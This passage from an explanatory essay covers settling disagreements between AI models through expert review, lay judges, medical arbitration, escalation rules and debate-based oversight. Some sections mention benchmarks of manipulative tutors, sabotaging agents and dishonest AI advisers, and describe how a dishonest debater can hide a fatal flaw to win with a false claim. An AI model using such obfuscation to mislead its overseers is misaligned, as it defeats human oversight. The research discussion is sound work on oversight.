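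Only 668 questions (27%) passed unchanged. The experts revised and approved another 1,143 (46%) and marked the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain. Some revisions corrected a faulty solution whose final answer was already right. But where the experts changed the question or the answer, leading models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, so many of the models' apparent errors had been errors in the exam. The models' role in the checking may have biased some corrections in their favour, although the experts made the final decisions.

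If each of the 1,143 revisions took two proposals and a final decision, all three costing as much as a GDPval review, the revisions would have cost $258 apiece, or about $295,000 in total, on top of the cost of the first stage.

Whether the experts could reach a verdict varied by subject. The table covers answers to the 1,832 questions that did not pass unchanged.

| Subject | Answer valid | Answer invalid | Uncertain |
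|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.6% | 36.8% | 3.6% |
| Biology and medicine | 58.6% | 38.2% | 3.2% |
| Physics, engineering, humanities and social science | Under 30% | Small remainder | About two thirds to three quarters |

Medicine was, perhaps surprisingly, as decidable as mathematics, because the disagreements were about exam questions rather than real patients. In one question, the official answer named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage causing a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. An expert could correct this from established anatomy, without examining anyone or waiting for test results.

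The shares of uncertain questions partly reflect the project's own rules. Zhai and colleagues limited the second stage to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and sent questions from fields with subjective conventions or no firm way to verify an answer to the uncertain set. The high shares in engineering and the humanities therefore don't show that experts tried to settle those questions and failed. Physics was included in the second stage, but only 30% of its unpassed questions were clearly well posed, and most of the others were uncertain. The faults that experts found in the wording of physics questions were usually ambiguities. Physicists may rely on assumptions that specialists in the same narrow field would share but an outside reviewer cannot confirm.

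"Uncertain" also covers several problems that need different remedies. Some questions need a rarer specialist or an authoritative source, which money can buy. Others need an assumption that the author never stated, and asking the author is the cheapest remedy. On still others, competent experts have looked at the evidence and still disagreed.

### Replacing experts with lay people

If experts are scarce, an operator might ask laypeople instead. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether laypeople could correct a model's mistakes. Over 420 people answered 1,586 questions that GPT-5-mini had also answered. They earned £15 an hour and took about three minutes per question, so each judgement cost about 75 pence. They could search the web and use AI tools, but not rely on AI alone.

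The researchers took the majority answer of three people and the model's most common answer in 20 attempts. They used 40% of the questions to choose confidence thresholds and tested the result on the other 952. In the version shown here, the people's answer replaced the model's only if the people were confident enough and the model was unsure enough.

| Task | Test questions | Lay majority | Model | Combined |
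|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (FACTS Search) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long texts (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Manipulative AI tutors (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
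| Dishonest AI advisers (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four questions, three from web search and one from science. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. Some of the apparent errors on Humanity's Last Exam may also be mistakes in the answer key, since the study used the original exam.

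The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy only to about 78%. Combined with the overall accuracies, this implies that the people were right on about 29% of the questions the model got wrong. It also implies that they were wrong on about 28% of all questions while the model was right. When exactly one side was right, it was the model about three times out of four. A lay majority would therefore be a poor way to settle disagreements, and if its disagreement with the model were used to send cases to an expert, it would raise many false alarms.

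Xu and colleagues chose which questions to hand over by the model's confidence, not by disagreement between two models. In the three tasks about deceptive AI, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A second model might have exposed some of the confident errors, but the study didn't test that. Handing over the right questions might have helped in these tasks, because people and the model noticed different things. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at spotting social manipulation and the model was better at spotting technical threats.

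The study doesn't show what specialists would have added. On GPQA Diamond, chemists and physicists would probably have corrected far more of the model's errors than lay people did, at a much higher price. A later section covers another option, giving cheaper judges hints or smaller questions.

### When every avoided review is expensive

At these prices, skipping the cases on which two models agree saves money. In the earlier worked example, where an error costs $1,000, sending every case to a perfect $86 expert costs $86 per case, while sending her only the disagreements costs $33, including the cost of errors that remain among the agreed cases.

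The objection is that experts may also struggle with the cases on which two models disagree. The next table applies the earlier formula for referee error to the same example, in which model A is wrong in half of all disputes.

| Expert's accuracy on disputed cases | Saving per case compared with checking nothing |
|---|---|
| 100% | $83 |
| 82% | $47 |
| 70% | $23 |
| 60% | $3 |
| 55% | −$7 |

Routing disputes to the expert breaks even when she is right on 58.6% of them. If she is less accurate, the operator would do better to accept A's answers and save her fee.

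#### Experts ruling on disagreements with AI

British breast screening comes closest to a test, though the disagreement is between a model and a person. Normally, two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and pairs of experts arbitrated. The women's records covered more than three years of follow-up, so the researchers could also count cancers that the original screening had missed.

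At one of the two screening centres in Warren and colleagues' study, experts arbitrated only disagreements. The published rates imply that they correctly dismissed about 1,610 of 2,158 disputed recalls, so they were right at least about three quarters of the time. That is well above 58.6%, but accuracy is misleading when cancer is rare. Someone who dismissed every disputed recall would have been right at least 89% of the time but would have missed every disputed cancer. An operator has to count missed cancers and false alarms separately because they cause very different amounts of harm.

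Counted that way, the results partly support the objection. The original screening had found 352 cancers. Across both centres, the AI system or the first reader flagged 349 of them, and 325 (93%) were still marked for recall after expert arbitration. They also flagged 124 cancers that the original screening had missed, but only about 31 of these (about 25%) were still marked for recall after arbitration.

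A referee may have good reason to reject a model's correct answer if the model gives bad evidence for it. The experts overruled the AI system on 93 women who did have cancer, and the researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the system had marked the wrong place, and the experts found no cancer there. In another 24, the system had marked only the cancer, and the experts still dismissed it.

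Despite these losses, the AI arrangement detected cancers and avoided false alarms about as well as two human readers. It also cut the number of screening reads by 46%, after allowing for mammograms that the system couldn't process. But it produced more disagreements, and arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. A larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, similarly found that total reading time fell by 32.1% while arbitration reads rose by 60.3%.

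In some clinics, radiographers read mammograms but don't arbitrate. Replacing them with a model lowers the total workload but increases the verification pressure on the arbitrators, who are the scarcest staff. An operator should therefore calculate Λ for the arbitrators alone before adding a model that will often disagree with the first reader.

Readers can also share errors, as models can. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of these, they had dismissed a correct AI warning. In the other 32, the first reader had missed the cancer too, so there was no dispute to arbitrate.

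#### Missing information and hard cases

The HealthBench data suggest that experts also split because some questions are ambiguous or incomplete. Other physicians had labelled many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The judges split on 13.2% of cases where the question was clear and the medicine settled, and on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. They split on 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or left out something a doctor would need to know.

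An operator can often supply missing information without a specialist. If models A and B disagree about the patient with joint pain because nobody recorded which drugs she takes, a receptionist can ask her. Filling such gaps won't remove most disagreements, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians split mostly on borderline answers. This is partly true by definition, because an answer counts as borderline when physicians split on it. When they left out each physician's own vote, the pattern remained but was much weaker. They cite stronger evidence from breast biopsies, where pathologists matched a reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category between benign and cancerous. When pathologists saw the same atypical biopsy again, they agreed with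 their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

On this evidence, experts' accuracy depends on the kind of dispute. They dismiss false alarms well but often fail on cases that people had already missed, and their own verdicts on some borderline biopsies are unstable. An operator should estimate an expert's accuracy separately for each kind of dispute, using past cases with known outcomes.

### What a second expert adds

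The obvious response to a doubtful ruling is to ask another expert. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) calculated how much this helps with moles and melanomas in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*. They had 187 pathologists each classify 48 skin samples into five levels of severity, and compared these classifications with the consensus of three experienced specialists. Difficult cases were far more common among the samples than in an ordinary laboratory.

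The researchers then combined the independent diagnoses by computer. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. Otherwise, the researchers added a third pathologist's diagnosis and used the majority, or the middle diagnosis if all three differed. This disagreement routing gives the same result as always using three diagnoses, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

| When the first pathologist's diagnosis gets a second opinion | Wrong diagnoses |
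|---|---|
| Never | 47.9% |
| Always | 44.8% |
| When the first pathologist wants one | 45.5% |
| When the first diagnosis is melanoma, including the earliest stage | 48.5% |

Second opinions on every sample removed only 3.1 percentage points of error. They cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%, but left the share that were too mild at about 42%. Voting corrects errors that vary from one pathologist to the next, but not a tendency they share, which in this study was to choose a milder diagnosis than the reference panel did.

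The first pathologists wanted a second opinion in 43.4% of readings. Granting only those requests achieved about three quarters of the improvement that came from getting a second opinion on every sample. Preventing one error took about 18 second opinions when only requests were granted and 32 when every sample was checked, not counting third opinions, so the pathologists' doubts were a useful guide to which readings needed checking. Seeking a second opinion only after a diagnosis of melanoma brought no improvement, because most errors were diagnoses that were too mild, and many of those never triggered a second opinion.

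A second opinion can add more when single readers are already fairly accurate. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of laboratory tests on breast tumours, second opinions raised agreement with the reference scores from 81% to 91%. A majority vote of three independent readers would do about as well on yes-or-no questions if each reader were right 81% of the time. Voting adds little when each reader is right only slightly more than half the time, as the earlier arithmetic on repeated opinions showed.

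Choosing a better first expert can help more than adding a second one. Piepkorn and colleagues found that general pathologists misclassified 66.2% of thin invasive melanomas, while those with special training in skin pathology misclassified 43.5%. Across all pathologists, routine second opinions lowered the misclassification rate for the same tumours only from 57.2% to 52.4%. An operator with money for two generalist opinions should first find out whether the same money would buy one from a specialist.

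## Disagreements with no single right answer

Experts can disagree because a question is hard, badly stated, or indeterminate. These cases look alike from outside but need different remedies. A hard question has an answer that competent judges would agree on, given enough evidence and time. A badly stated question has several readings, each of which may have a clear answer. An *indeterminate question* is one that competent judges would not agree on even if they had all the evidence and agreed on what the question meant. The 28% of Humanity's Last Exam that reviewers marked as uncertain probably included all three kinds.

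An operator can often tell whether a question is hard, badly stated or indeterminate by seeing what reduces the disagreement between models. More evidence helps when the question is hard, and more precise wording helps when it is badly stated. If neither helps, the question is probably indeterminate.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) similarly matched remedies to causes. People rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was. Where individual raters were unsure, the researchers added context. Where raters were sure but disagreed, a group discussed the item and wrote a guideline. In the worst tenth of cases, context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% to 26%, and guidelines reduced disagreement between raters by 11% to 22%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, so the wrong remedy can do slight harm as well as waste money.

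A reader can't always tell from an item why annotators disagree about it. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. When a tweet contains several such arguments, annotators may disagree because they lose track or because they have good reasons to pick different ones.

### A comment, a clause and a dilemma

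Suppose someone writes "Oh good, another car park" under a local news story, and model A calls the comment sarcastic but model B doesn't. If the writer's earlier comments show that she has campaigned against car parks for years, the question has a right answer that was hard to find. If nobody has said whether "sarcastic" includes mild irony, the question is badly stated. But if the operator wants to know how readers take the comment, and half of them take it as sincere, neither "yes" nor "no" is right. The operator can instead use a survey to find out what share of readers find it sarcastic.

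Most sarcasm is clear enough for annotators to agree on. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of texts in the West African language Yorùbá, all three annotators gave the same label to 363 of 436 items (83%).

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested whether discussion could settle the remaining cases. They put online workers who disagreed into small groups. Some groups discussed whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. Others discussed a question with official definitions, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After two rounds of discussion, each worker chose a label or "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to agree if members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. They were more likely to agree if one member wrote much more than the others, which suggests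 that some people gave in. Agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that the question had a right answer.

Suppose a contract says, "The supplier shall deliver the equipment and train the staff within 30 days." Model A applies the deadline to both duties, and Model B applies it only to the training. The parties' emails may show what they meant. But the question is unclear unless the operator has said whether she wants to know what the parties meant or what a court would hold, since the answers can differ. The parties may also never have shared a meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) explains that vague wording helps legislators pass a law, because each side can vote for the reading it prefers. Negotiators can likewise leave a contract vague so that both sides will sign, in which case there is no common intention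 to find.

Suppose a patient carries an inherited gene variant that raises the risk of cancer, and she forbids her doctor to tell her sister. Model A advises the doctor to stay silent, and model B advises the doctor to warn the sister. There are factual questions about how likely the sister is to carry the variant and whether treatment would help her, and a legal question about whether the law allows a warning. Even with these settled, some ethicists would put the patient's confidentiality first, and others the sister's health.

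Some philosophers hold that even such dilemmas have right answers, which is compatible with the definition of an indeterminate question. But if competent judges don't converge, the operator cannot find out which of them is more accurate.

Disagreements over values can also come from badly written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that set two values against each other. Three AI judges then checked the responses of the five OpenAI models against the rules OpenAI publishes for its models. By majority vote, the judges found a possible breach by all five models in 1.1% of random requests and in 5.1% of requests on which the five strongly disagreed. If five very different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules may well contradict one another. The judges also read the rules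 differently, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time.

Models can also agree on a question that divides people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares people's choices with those of frontier models in ten conflicts between values. In three of the ten, most of the models' responses went against the human majority. One of the three was honesty against equity, which divided people the most. Disagreement routing would often miss such a question because the models agree on it.

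### What an expert can add

An expert who answers a question with no single right answer is making a decision. In the earlier formula, the value of a ruling depends on the model's error rate on disputed cases and the referee's accuracy, neither of which can be measured here because nobody can establish which answers are errors. An ethicist who charges $1,000 is no more accurate about the two sisters than one who charges $100. Asking a hundred ethicists instead of ten gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it doesn't settle what the doctor should do.

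The doctor must still either warn the sister or stay silent, so the hospital needs a legitimate decision. It should come from people with the authority to make it, who have heard both sides and can give reasons they would also apply to the next family. Neither sister would have any reason to accept the result of a coin toss, even though it would be quicker.

Expertise still matters for the factual parts, because a committee that misunderstands the genetics may decide badly by its own standards. The hospital should pay to get those parts right and stop spending once the remaining disagreement is about values.

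### Which contested cases to escalate

Two content-moderation studies from 2026 examine how software might find the cases that need a human decision. Both measure human disagreement by how far people's ratings of the same comment differ.

#### Similar reasons, opposite verdicts

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested five AI agents on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection. All five used the same model, but one was instructed to focus on harm and the others on context, community norms, free expression and the law, respectively. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove each comment and wrote a justification. A program then measured how similar the justifications were. The verdicts counted as agreeing if at least four of the five matched.

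| Justifications | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Conflict | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Conflict | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached opposite verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak think the agents understand such a comment in the same way and differ only in how they weigh the values involved. The four patterns identified the quarter of comments that divided people most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the agents' votes. The ordering was the same with two other models. When the five sets of instructions were identical, the patterns no longer did better than simply measuring how much the justifications differed.

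The results support a narrower policy than escalating every conflict, which would send people 76% of the comments. But they don't support escalating only the 127, because people disagreed nearly as much about the 635. Automating cases in which the agents agree for similar reasons, as Wawer and Chudziak suggest, isn't clearly safe either. People disagreed more about those cases than about cases in which the agents agreed for different reasons, though that comparison rests on only 41 comments.

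The pattern also can't show why people disagree. One comment complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents that focused on harm and community norms favored removing it, while those that focused on free expression and the law favored keeping it. Their values may conflict, or the right decision may depend on who "these people" are. A moderator should read the rest of the conversation before sending the comment to whoever sets the policy.

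#### Disagreement and the cost of decisions

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a model on 142,658 comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. For $0.000025 per comment, the model estimated the probability that the comment was toxic and answered further questions, such as whether it contained a threat or an insult. Yadav compared two reasons for sending a comment to a person. One was low confidence, meaning a probability of toxicity close to 50%. The other was a high "spread", Yadav's term for the average uncertainty over six of the further questions.

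The spread identified the comments that divided people most with an AUROC of 0.75. Confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because the model's confidence was often high on sarcastic or coded comments that divided people. But when Yadav measured the cost of the resulting decisions, escalating by confidence did best. Its cost score was 0.504 (lower is better), compared with 0.542 for escalating by spread and 0.546 for escalating at random.

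The reason is how he defines the costs. He treats a missed toxic comment as five times as bad as a wrongly removed harmless one, so if a share p of raters call a comment toxic, leaving it up costs 5p and removing it costs 1 − p. Asking a person costs 0.5 and is supposed to settle the matter. The last column below compares that 0.5 with the cost of the lower-cost automatic action.

| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it | Cost of removing it | Saved by asking a person |
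|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Escalating a comment to a person helps most when about one rater in six objects to it, even though most people agree about such a comment. When raters split evenly, removing the comment is no worse than asking someone.

Escalating the comments the model was least confident about worked partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so only about 24% of raters called the comments it rated at 50% toxic, which is close to the one in six where escalation saves the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest 50% was worse than choosing at random. An operator with corrected probabilities should instead calculate the expected cost of the cheaper automatic action for each comment and escalate the comments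 where that cost is highest.

The spread also has limits. It scored only 0.52 on 7,599 comments from the collection that Wawer and Chudziak used. Yadav thinks the score was low because questions about kinds of toxicity don't match what divides people about hate speech.

Which cases an operator should escalate therefore depends on the purpose. To reduce the cost of mistakes, the operator should choose cases by expected cost, regardless of how divided people are. To get a legitimate decision on contested material, the operator needs a signal of human disagreement that has been tested on that kind of material. In Yadav's model, asking a person about a single evenly split comment saves nothing. But if that person's ruling also applies to nine similar comments, the cost of asking falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per comment, which saves 0.45 on each.

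### One ruling for many cases

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more each time someone applies them. A rule therefore costs less overall when the same question comes up often.

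He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested how much disagreement a few rulings can settle. Two experts in mathematics teaching had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of rules for labelling what tutors do. It has 29 labels, such as "giving a hint" and "prompting a correction", plus "none". Many of the distinctions between labels are matters of convention. The experts first chose different labels for 336 of 825 early utterances (41%), then agreed on one label for each by discussion. When two AI agents debated the same cases, starting from the experts' conflicting labels, they reached the experts' agreed label only about half the time.

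Six models from different companies used the first version of the codebook to label 6,595 new utterances. A program then picked 120 utterances on which the models disagreed, chosen to include as many competing labels as possible. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained their choices without seeing the models' answers. This took 169 minutes per expert. Another model then used the experts' labels and explanations to rewrite 24 of the codebook's entries.

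The researchers tested the resulting codebook by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled by consensus. They ran the same test on codebooks produced in other ways.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by AI alone | None | 53.1% |
| Rewritten by AI, then edited by experts | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
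| Rewritten from experts' answers to AI's questions | 179 minutes | 55.2–60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' rulings and reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Accuracy here means agreement with what the same two experts had decided. That is the right test for a convention, because once someone has set one, a model can be wrong about what it is.

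The AI's proposed edits helped little, probably because it had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose. In a study by He, Nadeem and colleagues, rewriting ambiguous rules made several models' judgements more consistent across 5,000 scenarios from chatbot conversations. But models can apply a rule consistently without doing what its writers wanted.

The comparison with the six-month codebook overstates the advantage of the rulings. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate, made afterwards, and cover the whole project, including labelling the test utterances. The experts made the 120 rulings in 2.8 hours, but they had already finished their final codebook and drew on six months of learning. They had also already edited proposals and answered questions in the other two exercises. Two experts new to the task might have done much worse.

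The study also doesn't show that disagreement is a good way to choose cases for rulings. No version had the experts rule on utterances picked at random, so 120 rulings with reasons on random utterances might have helped as much. Some indirect evidence supports targeting disagreements. F1, a combined measure of missed and wrongly applied labels, rose from 0.30 to 0.57 on the ten labels that divided the models most, and from 0.66 to 0.73 on the ten that divided them least. But labels with low scores have more room to improve, whichever cases the experts see.

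#### The cost per case

At an assumed $100 an hour, the two experts' time cost $563, or $4.69 per ruling. The table spreads the cost of one ruling over the later cases it covers, both for these experts and for a hospital ethics committee whose rulings cost an assumed $2,000 each.

| Later cases that one ruling covers | Tutoring ruling, per case | Committee ruling, per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.69 | $2,000 |
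| 10 | 47 cents | $200 |
| 1,000 | Half a cent | $2 |

Not every ruling will apply to a thousand cases, so for the tutoring study it is better to calculate the cost per correction from the total gain. An increase of 11.5 percentage points means about 760 corrected labels in a collection of 6,595 utterances, at 74 cents each. In a collection of a million utterances, the same increase would mean 115,000 corrected labels, at half a cent each.

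Spreading the cost of a ruling over more cases doesn't reduce the average damage per case from applying a rule where it doesn't fit. Kaplow also discusses rules that cover too much or too little. Suppose the committee's rule is wrong for 5% of the families it covers, perhaps because some patients fear violence from a relative, and each misapplication does $1,000 of damage. The average damage is $50 per case, whether the rule covers ten families or a thousand. With a thousand cases, the hospital should spend more on finding the exceptions than on the original ruling. If there is only one case, the hospital should decide it without trying to write a general rule.

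### When a rule hides the disagreement

A written rule can remove a dispute from the record without changing anyone's mind. Suppose moderators rule that comments like the one about "these people" may stay up. The models follow the rule and agree on all later comments of this kind, but half of the readers may still find them offensive. If most of those readers belong to the group under attack, the platform no longer has any sign that the group objects. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) discuss the case for treating disagreement among annotators as valuable information instead of a problem to minimise.

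A platform has to keep or remove each comment, however divided opinion is. If it decided case by case, the outcome would depend on which moderator was on duty, and similar comments would be treated differently. The platform can have a rule and still record how the judges split, who dissented and why, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. When no single action is necessary, nobody has to pick a winner. For example, a research data set can keep every rating, and readers can set their own filters.

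This reply is convincing only if someone can reopen the rule and has a reason to check it. Disagreement routing won't give them that reason, because it stops sending these comments to anyone once the models agree. So the operator has to show a random sample of the comments to people who haven't seen the rule and ask what they would have decided.

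## Narrowing a disagreement so that a cheaper judge can settle it

Many disagreements have a right answer but are too long or too technical for any referee the operator can afford. Laypeople, for instance, corrected few of a model's errors when they had to answer whole questions themselves. They might do better if the two models first reduced their disagreement to one small question, just as a disagreement between two programs can be reduced to a single input on which their outputs differ. One method of narrowing provably works for long calculations, and researchers have tried to extend it to arguments, with mixed results.

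### Halving a long calculation

Suppose a client whose computer is too slow to run a long program pays two servers to run it, and they return different results. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how she can still find the right result, provided at least one server is honest. Both servers start from the same state, meaning the same contents of memory, and end in different ones, so there must be a step before which their states match and after which they don't. The client only has to find that step and run it herself.

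Say the program counts the prime numbers up to 1,000,000. It goes through the numbers in order and adds one to a running count at each prime, so it takes a million steps. Server A's final count is 78,498 and server B's is 78,499. The client asks both for their count at step 500,000. A sends 41,538 and B sends 41,539, so their counts first differed somewhere in the first half. The client then asks about step 250,000 and continues this way, each time keeping the half where the counts match at the start and differ at the end. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, at most 20 questions narrow the disagreement to a single step. Both servers had counted 102 primes up to 560, but B counted 561 as the 103rd. The client divides 561 by 3, gets 187, and knows that B was wrong.

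She has done one step out of a million, and a program twice as long would need only one more question. But the method doesn't prove that A is right. If A also made a mistake, or both servers made the same one, she accepts a wrong count.

Most programs have a much larger state than one number, so the servers send a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the whole state. Finding two states with the same hash is practically impossible, so the client can compare hashes instead of gigabytes of data, and a server can't later change which state it claims to have reached without the client noticing. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum first presented the method in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), and they tested a prototype for ordinary Windows programs on cloud servers.

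### Narrowing a dispute about training a model

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Training consists of many similar steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the network's weights. If two servers train the same network on the same data and end up with different weights, the referee narrows the dispute in two phases.

In the first phase, the referee looks for the training step where the servers' results first differ. Each server saves its state at, say, 20 evenly spaced points and sends the referee a hash of each state. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and the servers rerun that interval with 20 more closely spaced points, repeating the process until they reach a single step. For a million training steps, this takes five rounds instead of the 20 that a binary search would take, and the servers repeat about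 5% of the training. With 100 points per round, they repeat about 1%, but the saved states for a model with 8 billion parameters then fill a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

The second phase searches within that one training step, which is a series of operations such as matrix multiplications. The servers send hashes for each operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the inputs match and the outputs don't, she repeats the operation herself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

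The method requires two honest servers to get the same result, down to the last bit. Ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee this, because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 plus 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and different models of processor split them differently. Without a fixed order, the referee could find a disagreement between two servers that had both done the work correctly.

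Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on one processor and 374% longer on another with less memory. At the 67% figure, two servers running RepOps use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one server running ordinary software. A cryptographic proof that a single server did the work correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the work itself. RepOps covers only training on a single processor per server with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models on many processors at once.

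Verde can determine whether a server ran a given program correctly, but it can't settle a disagreement between two language models about whether a patient has lupus. The models are different programs, and both may have run correctly.

#### One experiment to choose between two models

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a related method that needs no shared program. In its example, a researcher wants to know which of two models predicts protein interactions more accurately, but checking a single prediction requires an expensive experiment. She draws proteins at random, keeps those on which the models disagree, and asks two competing laboratories for the true results. If the laboratories' reports conflict, she runs just one of the disputed experiments herself. She then accepts every result from the laboratory that was right about that experiment, and picks the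 model with fewer errors.

In one version of the method, the researcher needs on the order of 1/ε² results to choose a model whose error rate exceeds the better model's by at most a fraction ε of that better rate, plus a small fixed margin. For ε = 10%, that is about a hundred results. The laboratories still have to run all those experiments, so the method saves effort only for the researcher. It also assumes that an honest laboratory is never wrong. The two laboratories that tested Claude's protein designs agreed on only 89% of them, so one experiment could easily discredit the more careful laboratory.

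### From calculations to arguments

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a similar way to judge answers that are too hard for people to check directly. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks one winner, the model that made the most true and useful statements. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

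Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. A proposes Alaska and B proposes Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If A has no better objection, the judge only has to check the claim about the express service, rather than compare the climate, prices and beaches of both places.

A dispute over code can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a single step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production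 system uses a different version, which a person can check without having read the code.

Irving and colleagues also apply halving to long arguments. A debater states what the first half of the argument establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to attack. A judge with limited computing time can check the answer to any problem in NP if someone supplies a proof, but with two perfect debaters the judge can, in theory, decide any problem in PSPACE. That class includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. It includes, for example, perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the last small question.

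Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. The agents could choose a misleading pixel, but they couldn't change its value. The researchers point out that debate needs facts like these that the judge can check, because debating whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

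### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving worked for the prime counts because each midpoint showed whether the servers had diverged before or after it. In an argument, however, a debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe this problem in *Debate update*, after testing debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and they had no solution.

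Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both models that the number has factors, but not what they are. A splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of the 600-digit number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but B can't tell which, because nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number. If B challenges the claim about a range chosen at random, A splits that range into ten again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, so A wins with a false claim.

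The judge could run the quick test herself here, but questions of medicine or law rarely have such a test. She also can't rule against every long argument in which B fails to find a flaw, because she can't tell a sound argument from one whose flaw B missed.

#### Estimating instead of locating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw. A, the *prover*, still splits its claim into smaller ones. B, the *estimator*, only gives the probability that each is true. A must then pick one of the smaller claims and state whether B's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. A gains points in proportion to B's error if it named the right direction, and loses points otherwise.

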